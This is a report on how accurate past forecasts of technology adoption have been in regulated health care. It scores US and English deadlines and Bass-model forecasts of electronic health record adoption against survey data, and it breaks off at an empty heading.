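# The accuracy of past forecasts of technology adoption in regulated sectors

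## How adoption forecasts are made and how they can be scored

Adoption is the share of possible users who have a technology, and an adoption forecast predicts that share at a later date. Companies use these forecasts to plan production, governments to set budgets, and academics to test theories of how new things spread. In regulated sectors, the law determines who may do the work, which services are paid for and who is liable for mistakes, and any of these rules can delay a useful product for years. For example, a hospital that wants software to read X-rays may need a regulator to clear the product, a licensed doctor to sign the report and an insurer to pay for it.

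Health care is a good sector for testing the accuracy of adoption forecasts under regulation because it has both dated forecasts and measured outcomes. Governments, budget offices, academics, consultants and vendors have published predictions about American medicine, and federal survey staff have repeatedly asked a national sample of office-based doctors about their records. *Use and Characteristics of Electronic Health Record Systems Among Office-based Physician Practices* (Hsiao and Hing, 2014) reports that the share of these doctors using some kind of electronic record rose from 18% in 2001 to 78% in 2013. Readers can use these figures to check a forecast made in 2005.

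In the United States, doctors' practices and hospitals buy the software, but most of their income comes from private insurers and two public programmes, Medicare (mainly for people over 65) and Medicaid (for people on low incomes). State boards license clinicians, the Food and Drug Administration clears software that counts as a medical device, and the federal health department decides what a record system must do to be certified. If a patient is harmed, the clinician and the hospital are the usual defendants. The split between buyer and payer affects adoption. *Predicting the Adoption of Electronic Health Records by Physicians* (Ford, Menachemi and Phillips, 2006) pointed out that a doctor pays for a record system while the savings from better care typically go to the insurer.

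An electronic health record (EHR) is software that holds a patient's clinical record. Computerized physician order entry (CPOE) is hospital software in which clinicians enter orders for drugs and tests. Electronic prescribing means sending a prescription to a pharmacy as structured data, so printed and faxed prescriptions do not count. Telehealth is care at a distance by video, telephone, message or remote monitoring, and published figures often cover only some of these. Clinical AI is software based on machine learning that helps diagnose patients, treat them or document their care, such as programs that flag suspected strokes on scans or draft visit notes from recordings.

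These categories overlap. *The Potential Benefits and Costs of Increased Adoption of Health Information Technology* (Hillestad, 2008), Senate testimony for the research organisation RAND, counted order entry among the functions that go with an electronic record. *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* (Kharrazi, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2018) used an industry scale from stage 0 to stage 7, with order entry at stage 4. A hospital can therefore have extensive electronic record-keeping but no order entry.

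### Four kinds of statement

Many of the figures people quote as forecasts are not forecasts. Suppose 30% of a country's clinics keep electronic records in 2025. The health minister announces that every clinic should have them by 2035. This is a target, the level the minister wants to reach. An analyst writes that she expects 65% of clinics to have them by 2035, which is a forecast. The budget office writes that 85% will have them by 2035 if parliament pays half the purchase price. This is a conditional forecast because it applies only if parliament pays. A consultant calculates that the country would save two billion a year if every clinic used electronic records fully. This is a potential estimate, which describes what could happen without claiming that it will.

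Suppose that by 2035 parliament has not paid and 60% of clinics have electronic records. The analyst's forecast was five points too high. The minister missed his target by 40 points, but he may never have expected to meet it. Nobody can say whether the budget office was right, because the money never came. The consultant's figure is neither right nor wrong, because it assumes full use, which did not happen. An average error across all four would be meaningless.

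OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals* distinguishes goals, or targets, which are "what you would like to have happen", from forecasting, which means predicting as accurately as possible from all the information available, including knowledge of future events that might matter. So in a regulated sector, a forecaster who knows that a subsidy bill is pending and leaves it out has made a conditional forecast, even if it isn't labelled as one. Kharrazi and colleagues explicitly assumed that health IT policy would not change and that there would be no dramatic advance in the technology, such as AI.

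The other important distinction is between potential and likely impact. In *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, objected that a RAND savings figure measured the potential impact of widespread adoption rather than the likely impact. CBO's own estimates compare what would happen under a proposed law with what would happen if current law stayed in place, and it expected health IT to keep spreading under current law. Such a conditional forecast contains two numbers, adoption with the law and adoption without it, and only one of them can ever be observed.

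### The S-curve and the Bass model

Adoption plotted against time usually forms a stretched S, called a diffusion curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and flattens near the top. The best-known formula for it comes from the marketing scholar Frank Bass. His *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) assumes that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought. He tested the model on sales of eleven consumer durables.

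Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, derive the formula in a few steps. Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. For someone who has not, the chance of adopting at any moment is p + qF, expressed as a yearly rate. The share still to adopt is 1 − F. Multiply the two and you get the speed at which adoption grows:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The coefficient p measures outside influence, such as advertising, vendors and government campaigns, which affects people regardless of how many others have adopted. The coefficient q measures imitation, which matters more as F rises because there are more earlier adopters to copy. If p is larger than q, growth is fastest at the start and then slows. If q is larger, growth speeds up until F reaches (q − p)/2q, which is just under one half when p is small relative to q, and then slows, producing an S-curve.

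The equation has an exact solution, in which (p + qF)/(1 − F) grows by a factor of e^((p+q)t) over t years. If 18% of doctors have a technology today, p is 0.01 and q is 0.2, this quantity starts at 0.046/0.82, or 0.056. After 11 years it has grown about tenfold, to 0.565, and solving for F gives 73%. The coefficients are illustrative, and the table shows what happens when only q changes.

| q | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 11 years | Years until 50% |
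|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 20.4% | 22.8% | 49% | 11.4 |
| 0.2 | 18% | 22.0% | 26.4% | 73% | 6.5 |
| 0.3 | 18% | 23.7% | 30.4% | 88% | 4.6 |

The slow and fast curves in the table are only 3.3 points apart after one year but 39 points apart after 11. A forecaster with a couple of years of data therefore has to tell them apart using differences that ordinary survey noise can produce. Ford and colleagues, who made an early Bass forecast for doctors' records, averaged four surveys of small practices for 2003 and got 18.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. A band of one standard deviation either side is 3.6 points wide, which is more than the gap between the curves after one year. They also had only three yearly data points to fit, while Lilien and colleagues call for at least four.

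*Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, by Van Den Bulte and Lilien, used real and simulated data to show that the usual fitting method also errs in a particular direction when the data stop early. In conditions typical of marketing, it can put the ceiling (the share that will ever adopt) 20% too low, p 20% too low and q 30% too high. With those errors applied to the middle row of the table, the curve gives 69% after 11 years instead of 73%, which looks fairly accurate, but 79% after 20 years instead of 95%. The high q partly offsets the low ceiling at first, but later the ceiling limits adoption. The paper concluded that the bias is large enough to make long-term prediction with such models problematic.

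A good fit to past data gives little assurance that a forecast will be accurate. Bower (2005), in *The Diffusion and Value of Healthcare Information Technology*, noted that S-shaped curves often explain more than 99% of the variation in a completed adoption history, but judged extrapolation from early data quite unreliable. Almost any S-shaped formula will fit the data once the bend is visible, but a forecaster needs to know where the bend will be before it appears. Lenk and Rao (1990), in *New Models from Old*, similarly criticized rival methods, some of which gave reasonable forecasts only after the sales series had passed its inflection point.

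The basic model assumes that p and q never change, which causes the most difficulty in regulated sectors. When a law starts paying doctors to adopt a technology, as the HITECH Act of 2009 did for EHRs, it changes the conditions under which the forecaster estimated p and q. Bass and two co-authors later proposed a generalised version that multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation by a term x for price and advertising. In that version, a policy that doubled x would make adoption proceed twice as fast, so the middle curve would reach 73% in five and a half years instead of eleven. The forecaster still has to guess x, and Lilien and colleagues recommend using managerial judgement to estimate the effect of marketing effort. A forecaster facing a subsidy is in much the same position, but must also guess whether the law will pass.

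### Analogies and surveys

Forecasters who distrust early data, or have none, can assume that a new technology will spread in the same way as a similar past one. RAND did this for EHRs in 2005. The method avoids fitting a curve to three noisy points, but it makes the forecast depend on which past technology they choose. Ford and colleagues list coefficients for several medical devices, including ultrasound imaging, which has a p of zero to three decimal places and a q of 0.51. With those values, adoption that starts at 18% reaches 98% in 11 years. Few people would treat a record system as equivalent to an ultrasound machine, since the record changes everybody's working day, but the example shows how much the choice matters. Lilien and colleagues add that nearly all the available histories are of successes, so forecasts by analogy tend to be optimistic unless the forecaster allows for outright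 failure.

The set of similar past cases is called the reference class, and a careful forecaster would use the spread of outcomes across the whole class rather than a single favourite case.

The remaining method is to ask people. A market researcher asks possible buyers whether they intend to buy, or a consultant asks a panel of experts when they expect adoption to happen. People may not act on their intentions, because doing so depends on money, time and products that work. Hsiao and Hing report that in 2013, 69% of office-based doctors had applied or planned to apply for the federal payments that rewarded use of electronic records. Only 13% of all office-based doctors both intended to take part and had a system able to support 14 of the 17 core requirements of the scheme's next stage. Many of the others may have upgraded later, so the gap doesn't prove that they failed to follow through,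 but it shows that stated intentions can far exceed the equipment in place at the time.

Bower described a better method than any of these, a statistical model of each practice's or hospital's decision whether to adopt, which would link a change in policy to the number of new adopters. He rejected it as infeasible because no theory or data set could support it.

### The scoring rule

For each forecast in the cases that follow, this report records who made it, when, how far ahead it looked, what quantity it predicted, what condition it depended on, and how it defined adoption. Two numbers measure its accuracy. The error in points is forecast adoption minus actual adoption, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. The timing error is the year adoption reached the forecast level minus the year the forecaster named, so a positive timing error means adoption came later than forecast.

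Suppose an analyst wrote in 2006 that 60% of office-based doctors would use some kind of electronic record in 2012. *Office-based Physician Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026), from the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), puts the actual figure at 51% in 2010 and 72% in 2012. The error is −12 points, meaning the forecast was too low. Adoption passed 60% around 2011, so the timing error is about −1 year, meaning the forecast date was too late.

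Scoring a forecast requires both its error in percentage points and its error in time, because the S-curve is steep in some places and flat in others. On the middle curve of the worked example, adoption takes less than a year to rise from 45% to 50%, but about three and a half years to rise from 90% to 95%. An error of five points may therefore correspond to a timing error of a few months or several years. If adoption has not yet reached the forecast level, the timing error is only a minimum. A forecast that gave no date cannot be scored.

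The same arithmetic applies to targets, but the result is a shortfall, not a forecasting error. An estimate of potential use is scored only if its author also predicted a level of use by some date. If a forecast's stated condition was not met, the error still measures how far the forecast was from the outcome, but it reflects both the forecaster's judgement and the effect of whatever changed.

Forecasts that include probabilities can be scored better, usually with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 70% chance that most clinics would have electronic records by 2030 scores 0.09 if they do and 0.49 if they don't. With many forecasts, it is also possible to check whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

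Most published forecasts of health technology cannot get such a score because they give a single number, or a set of scenarios without probabilities. Ford and colleagues, for example, made optimistic and conservative curves by adding and subtracting the standard deviation of the survey estimates. The range between the curves reflects only disagreement among surveys about the recent past, and makes no allowance for a new law, which was probably the larger uncertainty. Even with probabilities attached, a handful of forecasts about one country's doctors would be too few to learn much about anyone's calibration, especially since a single law can make them all wrong at once.

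### What counts as having an electronic record

The definition of adoption can decide whether a forecast looks right. Years may separate buying, installing and using a system. A hospital might sign a contract in one year, switch the system on two years later, and five years after that still have half of its doctors writing orders by hand. A vendor counting contracts and a researcher counting orders entered in the system would report very different levels of adoption for the same hospital.

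Use itself has several official measures. ONC has counted doctors with "any" EHR, meaning a record that is wholly or partly electronic, excluding billing systems. It has also counted those with a "basic" EHR, which must perform seven specified functions, including storing clinicians' notes, ordering medications and displaying laboratory results, and those with a "certified" EHR, which meets the federal health department's technical requirements. The score for a 2005 forecast that 80% of office-based doctors would "have electronic records" in 2014 could therefore depend on which measure was used.

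| ONC measure | 2008 | 2014 | 2024 | Error of an 80% forecast for 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any EHR | 42% | 83% | 95% | −3 points |
| Certified EHR | no figure | 74% | 91% | +6 points |
| Basic EHR | 17% | 51% | no figure | +29 points |

The same forecast can be nearly perfect, slightly high or badly wrong, depending on which measure of adoption its author meant, and many authors did not say. The fair approach is to score a forecast against the measure that matches it most closely and, where two fit equally well, to report both results.

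Changes of measure within a single series are a worse problem, because the chart hides them. ONC's *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* shows adoption rising from 59% in 2013 to 97% in 2014 among hospitals, and from 48% to 74% among doctors. According to the note to the table, ONC switched from the basic to the certified measure between those two years. ONC's newer figures put basic adoption among doctors at 51% in 2014, so on an unchanged definition the rise was about 3 points, and the other 23 came from the switch. Someone who scored a forecast for 2013 against the basic measure and a forecast for 2014 against the certified one would mistake the change of measure for excessive caution in the second forecast.

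The score also depends on which doctors are counted. The doctor survey leaves out radiologists, anaesthetists, pathologists and federal employees. Ford and colleagues forecast adoption only in practices of ten or fewer doctors, which they expected to be the last to adopt, so comparing their curve with a figure for all office-based doctors would make their forecast look too low. The survey method also changed. Hsiao and Hing report that the figures up to 2007 come from in-person interviews, those for 2008 to 2010 from interviews and a postal survey combined, and those from 2011 from the postal survey alone.

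Finally, official reports of the same survey can give different adoption rates. For the 2024 survey of doctors, ONC and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs the survey, both put adoption of any EHR at 95%. But CDC's *NEHRS Results and Publications* puts adoption of certified systems at 83.6%, while ONC puts it at 91%. In the 2019 survey, 15% of doctors answered "don't know" when asked whether their system was certified, and ONC considers the resulting 72% an underestimate. A forecast error of less than about five points is therefore weak evidence for or against a forecaster.

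Scoring forecasts will get harder because ONC is ending its formal reports on electronic health record adoption. It describes *Office-based Physician Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008-2024* as its final formal report on doctors and *Non-Federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008–2024* as its last on hospitals. The decision is reasonable because adoption is close to universal among both groups, but it means that the best-measured technology in health care has little adoption left to forecast.

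## Government deadlines for paperless records in the United States and England

In 1991 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government, set a ten-year deadline for replacing paper records. Ford and colleagues estimated that fewer than 1% of doctors in small practices had electronic records at the time. In *Improving Patient Records*, the committee judged that computer-based records could be "well established within a decade" in most doctors' and dentists' offices, clinics and hospitals. This depended on a concentrated effort with leadership, money and incentives, and on systems that were affordable and at least minimally acceptable to their users.

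The decade ended in 2001, when 18% of office-based doctors used any kind of electronic record. A majority did not use one until 2010, nine years late. The committee had also wanted much more than a digital chart. Its list of twelve attributes included a lifelong record joining up care from different places, and software that helps clinicians solve problems. It thought no existing system was comprehensive enough to qualify. Adoption by ONC's basic measure, which is still far less demanding than the committee's list, reached 51% in 2014, thirteen years late. Nobody can calculate the shortfall for hospitals, because as late as 2006, according to the journalist John Reichard (2006), a partly federally funded study found no reliable data on how many had electronic records.

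It is harder to say whether the committee's judgement was wrong, since the first condition never held. *Countdown to 2001* (Detmer and Steen, 1995) found more money for research but little for installing systems. The federal government had been slow to fund the institute that was supposed to lead the effort. Unlike the Netherlands and Britain, it offered doctors no financial incentive to use electronic records, and insurers were not paying for them either. An update of the committee's study, covered in *Landmark study update sees slow progress in CPR* (1998), concluded that the universal computer record remained "as elusive as ever". As a strictly conditional forecast, the 1991 statement is untested. But anyone planning around it also needed to know how likely the conditions were, and the committee gave no probabilities.

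Later writers overstated the goal. *Electronic Health Records*, in Issues in Science and Technology, described it as "ubiquitous use", and Ford and colleagues as a call for paperless records. If the goal had been universal use, the 2001 shortfall would have been 82 percentage points instead of 32.

### "Most" or "every" American

President George W. Bush set the next ten-year deadline on 26 April 2004, in a speech to community college leaders in Minneapolis. He said that "every American must have a personal electronic medical record", which patients would control and could give to a doctor when needed (White House, *President Unveils Tech Initiatives for Energy, Health Care, Internet*, 2004). *Transforming Health Care*, the plan the White House published the same day, promised electronic records for "most Americans". Under the plan, doctors and hospitals would share records with each other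 if the patient agreed, and patients could decline to take part.

Press reports differed on whether President Bush wanted electronic records for most Americans or for all of them. Hawryluk (2004), in *President launches push for electronic records; funds for project still in question*, described a personal record for most Americans that doctors could open and add to. When Bush pledged $125 million for demonstration projects, InternetNews' *Bush Pledges E-Medical Records For Americans* reported that he wanted a record for every American.

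The two wordings set targets of very different difficulty. If 20% of doctors had an electronic record in 2004, and p, the outside influence in the Bass model, stays at the illustrative 0.01 used earlier, reaching 50% in ten years requires an imitation coefficient q of about 0.11, close to that of the slowest curve in the earlier table. Reaching 95%, a lenient reading of "every", in the same period requires a q of about 0.41, well above that of the fastest curve.

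No survey of doctors measures what share of Americans have a record, so doctors' adoption is the nearest available measure.

| Deadline as worded | Measure | Level in the deadline year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991: majority of doctors' offices by 2001 | Any EHR | 18% | 32 points short, 9 years late |
| 2004 plan: "most Americans" by 2014 | Any EHR | 83% | Met, 4 years early |
| 2004 plan: "most Americans" by 2014 | Basic EHR | 51% | Met, on time |
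| 2004 speech: "every American" by 2014 | Any EHR | 83% | 17 points short, more than 10 years late |

The share of doctors who keep electronic records is an imperfect measure of the share of patients who have them. If a patient sees two doctors, and each independently has an 83% chance of keeping electronic records, there is a 97% chance that at least one does, which is close to "every American", and a 69% chance that both do. The written plan called for complete information wherever the patient went, which requires both doctors to keep electronic records and their systems to exchange data. Bush's version was a record that the patient controls, and the share of doctors with software doesn't measure that.

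The confusion also affected how people read forecasts. Ford and colleagues correctly predicted that adoption would not be universal by 2014. But Nextgov, reporting on their work in *Study*, said that electronic records for *most* Americans would probably take nearly another decade. Four years later, most office-based doctors had an electronic record system on the any-EHR measure.

### England's deadlines

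England has one dominant public payer, the National Health Service (NHS), and its hospitals belong to public bodies called trusts. Tony Blair's government first set out an ambition to move the NHS from paper to digital in 1998, according to *Digital NHS 'distant reality'* (Pye, 2026). *Anatomy of Success* (2026), by the British think tank the Fabian Society, quotes a description of the first national attempt as "the biggest failure in the history of the UK public sector" and warns that repeating the mistakes could cost taxpayers £21 billion. Salford Royal hospital began moving its notes off paper in 2000 and Leeds in 2003, and BMJ Group's *A paper-free NHS remains a distant reality, suggests BMJ analysis* lists both as still in transition in August 2026.

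Later targets were narrower. In 2022 the health secretary, Sajid Javid, set a target for 90% of hospital trusts to have an electronic patient record (EPR), the NHS's name for an EHR. Healthcare Management's *Analysis finds 'dramatic acceleration' in EPR adoption* gives the deadline as March 2024, but official documents give December 2023. *Letter from Lord Markham OPQ on NHS Targets* (Markham, 2024) applies the 90% target to 206 trusts.

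The government counts this target as met on time, and it probably was, though narrowly. A written answer in UK Parliament's *Medical Records* (2023) reported that 21 trusts had no system in mid-November 2023. That left 185 of the 206 trusts, or 89.8%, with one, a single trust short of the target with about six weeks to go. HTN's *NHS England board discuss EPR coverage, digital maturity* (2025) reported that 19 trusts still had no system in March 2025. If both counts followed the same rules, the number without a system had fallen by only two in sixteen months. Most of the trusts without one in 2023 were still choosing a supplier or writing a business case, so a long delay was likely whatever deadline ministers set.

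Digital Health's *94% of NHS acute trusts have an EPR in place, finds report* noted that the deadline for full adoption, which applied to the remaining trusts, had moved from March 2025 to March 2026. The definition of full adoption also loosened. In *Frontline Digitisation Programme*, the formal assessment by the official who answers to Parliament for the money, Jones (2025) described the ambition as 100% of trusts either having a record system or implementing one. A trust can therefore count towards 100% coverage while its doctors still write on paper.

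Officials also published differing forecasts of how many trusts would have a record system by March 2026. In March 2025, HTN reported that NHS England, the body that runs the service, expected 96%. That October, a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *NHS* (2025) gave 98%. In *Digitising the frontline*, NHS England expected 95% of trusts to have implemented or upgraded a system, with the rest still carrying out their plans.

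The latest official measurement is 93%, from a 2025 self-assessment described in NHS England's *Preparing the NHS for digital-by-default*. Digital Health's *Only 30% of trusts with EPRs have integrated data flows, finds DMA* reports that 205 trusts completed it. The Health Foundation, a charity that studies health care, gave 91% for May 2025. The share may well have risen since, but if it was still 93% in March 2026, the three forecasts were between two and five points too high. After the deadline, the minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Medical Records* (2026) was that almost all trusts had a system "in place, or in delivery". That can't be used to check a forecast of installed systems, because it includes systems still being delivered. A market analysis reported by Healthcare Management found only two trusts that had neither installed a system nor agreed to buy one, but this doesn't show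 how many had installed one.

Having a record system turns out to be a long way from working without paper.

| What is counted | Share of English trusts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Has an EHR, 2025 | 93% | NHS England |
| Meets the national standard for core digital capability, late 2025 | 56% | Jones |
| Has fully integrated two-way data flows, 2025 | 30% | NHS England |
| Prescribes drugs entirely electronically, 2026 | 24% | BMJ Group |
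| Reports keeping clinical notes on paperless systems, 2026 | 21% | BMJ Group |

The last two rows come from *The BMJ*'s freedom of information requests, which 184 trusts answered, so their base differs slightly from that of the other rows. The trusts classified themselves, and some that called themselves fully electronic said they still used paper for patient notes in specific departments, so 21% may be too high. A 2022 forecast that 90% of English hospitals would be digital by 2026 would be about right or about 70 points too high, depending on the definition of "digital". The BMJ Group says its figures had changed little since a similar audit in 2023. Over the same period, official coverage rose from 90% to nearly 100%.

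Ministers have since adopted another goal, a single patient record that brings a patient's data into one system. In Hansard's *NHS Trusts* (2026), the health secretary, James Murray, promised up to £10 billion for NHS technology by 2028–29, including this record. The single record is much closer to what the American committee wanted in 1991.

### Is a deadline a forecast?

One defence of a missed deadline is that nobody meant it as a prediction. Governments set deadlines to make people act, and a deadline that everyone would meet anyway has no effect. Suppose adoption would have reached 30% without a deadline, the government sets a target of 60%, and adoption reaches 45%. Adoption fell 15 points short of the target, but the deadline also raised it by 15 points. Scoring the deadline as a failed forecast would penalize the government for a policy that worked.

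The 1991 committee made this argument itself. It considered a less aggressive target, such as twenty years, and rejected it because it feared a loss of momentum. So it picked the date at least partly for its effect on other people. As a forecast, the rejected date would have been much better. Twenty years from 1991 is 2011, and the share of office-based doctors with any electronic record passed half in 2010. (Congress had by then passed the HITECH Act, which the committee couldn't have known about, so luck played some part.)

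This defence is reasonable, but any failed prediction can be relabelled as an aspiration afterwards. One way to check is to look at how people spent money at the time. If a government really expected most doctors to have electronic records by a given date, its budget should have provided the means, and companies selling the software should have been preparing for the orders.

By this test, the date Bush set in 2004 was not an expectation, since people close to the programme evidently did not plan on it. The White House plan proposed $100 million for demonstration projects, when the country, by the government's own account, spent over $1.6 trillion a year on health care. Bush told the new national coordinator for health IT not to rely on additional federal money, and AJMC's *10 Years After the Revolution* reports that Congress then removed the office's entire $50 million budget request for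 2005. Karen Bell, who directed the office's work on adoption, warned in October 2006 that without action on reimbursement and other issues the country would not move fast enough to meet what she called "the president's hope". The study's co-author David Blumenthal estimated that about half of doctors would have electronic records by 2014 at the current rate.

The evidence on whether vendors believed the date is weaker. Detmer and Steen wrote that the committee's attributes were guiding vendors as they developed their systems, but vendors could follow the specification without believing the date. Ford and colleagues noted that by 2006 many early vendors had gone out of business or were financially precarious. This would be surprising in an industry filling orders for a national deadline, although young software markets often lose firms.

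England's recent programme is a much clearer case of trusts and suppliers taking a deadline seriously, because both committed large sums to it. Jones put its whole-life cost at £2.034 billion, with the government matching what more than 160 trusts spend. Healthcare Management credits Javid's target with speeding up procurement. The largest contract in the year to March 2026 was a £222 million deal for four trusts in Somerset and Dorset to share a system from the American company Epic.

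English officials also published forecasts alongside their targets. In November 2025 Jones reported that 56% of trusts met the national standard, forecast that 70% would by March 2026, and described confidence in reaching that figure as high. Meeting the forecast required a rise of 14 percentage points in about four months. The forecast can be scored because it gives a number, a date and a level of confidence.

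A deadline can therefore be scored as a forecast when the people who set it also say they expect to meet it and pay for the work. Otherwise it is only a target, but the shortfall is still worth recording because readers often take official dates at face value. A software company that planned its 2001 sales around the deadline set in 1991 would have suffered from the 32-point gap regardless of what the committee intended.

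### One payer or many

One might expect deadlines to be more accurate in England, because the same government sets the date, pays for the record systems and owns the hospitals. In the United States in 2004, the federal government could set standards and use its own programmes as an example, but thousands of separate practices had to decide to buy the systems, and much of the benefit went to insurers.

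The record only partly supports this. England met its 90% target and the United States missed its 1991 date by a wide margin, but the tasks were very different. The American committee looked ten years ahead from a starting point near zero. Javid set his target less than two years ahead, and most trusts probably already had a system by then, since 185 of them did by late 2023 and large hospitals take years to buy and install one. Almost any deadline would look accurate with a short horizon and a high starting point. The Fabian Society uses England's longer effort, which began with the same kind of central control, as a warning.

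Payment seems to explain adoption better than ownership does. Adoption of electronic records among American doctors roughly doubled between 2008 and 2014, when the HITECH payments made the federal government act like a single payer for this one purpose. Adoption was already growing before the law, so the payments don't explain the whole rise. Without them, though, the deadline set in 2004 might have looked much worse, and Bush's staff could not have predicted then that a different president would sign the law five years later.

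Central control can make results harder to check. In England the organisations responsible for meeting the target also decide what counts as meeting it, and by 2025 they were counting trusts that had not finished installing a system. In the United States doctors report what they use directly in a federal survey, although ONC has also changed its preferred measure. A central payer can meet a deadline by funding the work properly or by relaxing the definition, and both happened in England.

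## Statistical forecasts of record adoption by doctors

In January 2006, less than two years after President Bush set the 2014 deadline, Ford and colleagues published a Bass-model forecast of whether doctors would meet it. They studied practices of ten or fewer doctors, where nearly 60% of American physicians worked. Because these practices were late adopters, a forecast for them would also show when the whole system could do without paper.

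The forecasters had to piece together the several years of adoption figures their model needed from six sources. For 2001 they used a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, and for 2002 a study of family physicians. For 2003 they averaged figures from the federal survey, a larger study of doctors' use of technology, a study of one network of primary care practices, and an article in the trade magazine *Modern Healthcare*. These sources covered different doctors, so part of the apparent rise between 2001 and 2003 may only reflect differences between surveys.

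They then adjusted p and q in a spreadsheet until the curve's errors over the three years added to roughly zero, with no year off by more than half a percentage point. They fitted the optimistic and conservative curves the same way, and the three curves reached 95%, 90% and 87% in 2024.

This procedure allows more than one curve, because an estimate half a point too high in 2003 can cancel one half a point too low in 2001. If the figures to be matched were 13.6% in 2001 and 18.3% in 2003, the spreadsheet could accept a curve rising from 13.1% to 18.8% or one rising from 14.1% to 17.8%. With p set to zero for simplicity, the steeper curve reaches 71% in 2014 and 95% in 2024, while the flatter one reaches 50% and 80%.

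The central forecast of 90% for 2024 also implies adoption of 62% in 2014. That is the 2014 value of a Bass curve with p = 0.005 and q = 0.165, which passes through 18.3% in 2003 and 90% in 2024 and, like the curve Ford and colleagues reported, is below 1% in 1991. Similar reconstructions give about 72% for the optimistic curve and 56% for the conservative one. These figures depend on the assumption that the curves eventually reach 100%, as they do when a forecaster estimates only p and q. Ford and colleagues described adoption as reaching a plateau around 2024. If they meant that it would stop at 90%, their curve must have climbed faster and would have been between 70% and 80% by 2014.

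### What doctors did

The federal survey of office-based doctors measured actual adoption. Burt, Hing and Woodwell, in *Electronic Medical Record Use by Office-Based Physicians*, reported that use of any electronic record rose by 31% between 2001 and 2005, from 18.2% to about 24%. *Trends in Electronic Health Record System Use Among Office-based Physicians*, published by NCHS, the statistics centre that runs the survey for CDC, covers 2007 to 2012. CDC published the detailed figures for 2008 and 2009. Jamoom, Yang and Hing (2016) reported figures for certified systems in 2013 and 2014 in *Adoption of Certified Electronic Health Record Systems and Electronic Information Sharing*. ONC's figures extend the series to 2024.

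| Year | Any EHR | Basic EHR | Fully functional EHR | Certified EHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 18.2% | – | – | – |
| 2005 | about 24% | – | – | – |
| 2007 | 34.8% | 11.8% | 3.8% | – |
| 2008 | 42% | 16.7% | 4.4% | – |
| 2009 (preliminary) | 43.9% | 20.5% | 6.3% | – |
| 2012 | 71.8% | 39.6% | 23.5% | – |
| 2013 | 78% | 48% | – | 67.5% |
| 2014 | 83% | 51% | – | 74.1% |
| 2024 | 95% | – | – | 91% |

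A fully functional system does everything a basic one does and more. In 2007, one in nine doctors who used some kind of electronic record had a fully functional system. By 2012, one in three did.

These figures cover practices of every size, but Ford and colleagues forecast adoption only in small ones. In ONC's 2024 survey, 86.1% of doctors working alone used an EHR of any kind, as did 94.2% in practices of two or three and 97.9% in practices of four to ten. Weighting these by the number of doctors in each group gives 93% for all practices of ten or fewer. The same calculation for certified systems gives 88%.

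The central forecast of 90% for 2024 was three points too low for adoption of any electronic health record and two points too high for adoption of a certified one. The forecast was made eighteen years ahead, and its errors are as small as can be measured with this survey. The conservative curve, at 87%, missed by about seven points at most.

The 2014 figure for small practices takes more estimating. Heisey-Grove and Patel (2015) reported in *Any, Certified, and Basic* that 64% of solo doctors and 97% of doctors in practices of eleven or more had some kind of EHR. The overall rate was 83%, so if large practices employed 31% of office-based doctors, as they did in 2024, about 77% of doctors in practices of ten or fewer had one. If the share in large practices was between 20% and 40%, the estimate ranges from 74% to 80%. The equivalent estimate for certified systems is about 70%.

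The 2006 curve put adoption at about 62% in 2014, which was roughly 15 points too low on the any-EHR measure and 8 points too low on the certified-EHR measure. If the curve did flatten at 90%, most of that error disappears.

### The 2009 revision

In 2009 Ford, Menachemi and two new co-authors fitted the model again, using more data. According to Blavin and Buntin's *Forecasting the Use of Electronic Health Records* (2013), the model used 13 studies conducted between 2001 and 2008 and predicted that 47% of doctors in small practices would have an EHR by 2014. Ford and his co-authors concluded that federal promotion of electronic records had increased doctors' resistance to them.

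The revised forecast was about 30 percentage points too low for use of any EHR and 23 points too low for use of a certified one. Among all office-based doctors, use of any EHR passed 47% around 2010, about four years earlier than forecast, though the gap was perhaps slightly smaller for small practices. The 2006 forecast, made with less data, was about twice as accurate for 2014.

The federal survey, which used the same interview method throughout, found that use of any EHR grew by about 1.4 percentage points a year from 2001 to 2005 and about 5.5 points a year from 2005 to 2007, which doesn't support the idea that adoption slowed after 2004. A more likely explanation for the low forecast is that researchers were adopting stricter definitions of an electronic record while doctors were buying more of them. *Best Estimates of EHR Adoption*, a 2007 slide from the federal Agency for Healthcare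 Research and Quality, gave 17% as the best estimate for doctors' offices. That year the federal survey found that 34.8% of doctors had some kind of electronic record and 11.8% had a basic one. *How to successfully select and implement electronic health records (EHR)* put use in small practices in 2006 at between 14% and 25%. Compared with an average of 18.3% for 2003, these two estimates would suggest that almost nothing had changed in three years.

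The forecast is consistent with the 13 studies having mixed the two definitions. If the 2009 curve started from the same 18.3% in 2003, it must have passed through about 27% in 2007 to reach 47% in 2014, and 27% lies between the any-EHR and basic figures for 2007. This isn't proof, because small practices lagged behind large ones and would have pulled the average down anyway. But a slowdown in buying and a stricter survey question both appear as a lower q in a Bass model, so the model can't be used to separate them.

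The 2009 forecast looks much better when compared with basic EHR use. Only 51% of all office-based doctors had a basic EHR in 2014, and Heisey-Grove and Patel found that fewer than a third of solo doctors and fewer than half of those in practices of two to five used all the basic functions. The figure for small practices was therefore below 51%, close to the forecast of 47%. However, both forecasts relied on a 2003 figure of 18.3%, which matches the any-EHR series, so any-EHR use is the fairest measure for scoring them.

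Congress passed the HITECH Act the same year the revision came out, and the forecast did not account for its payments. The payments explain part of the error, but probably not all of it, since 51% of office-based doctors already used some kind of EHR in 2010, the year before the first payments. How much they explain depends on what adoption would have been without them, which the budget office tried to estimate for Congress.

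### Asking people instead

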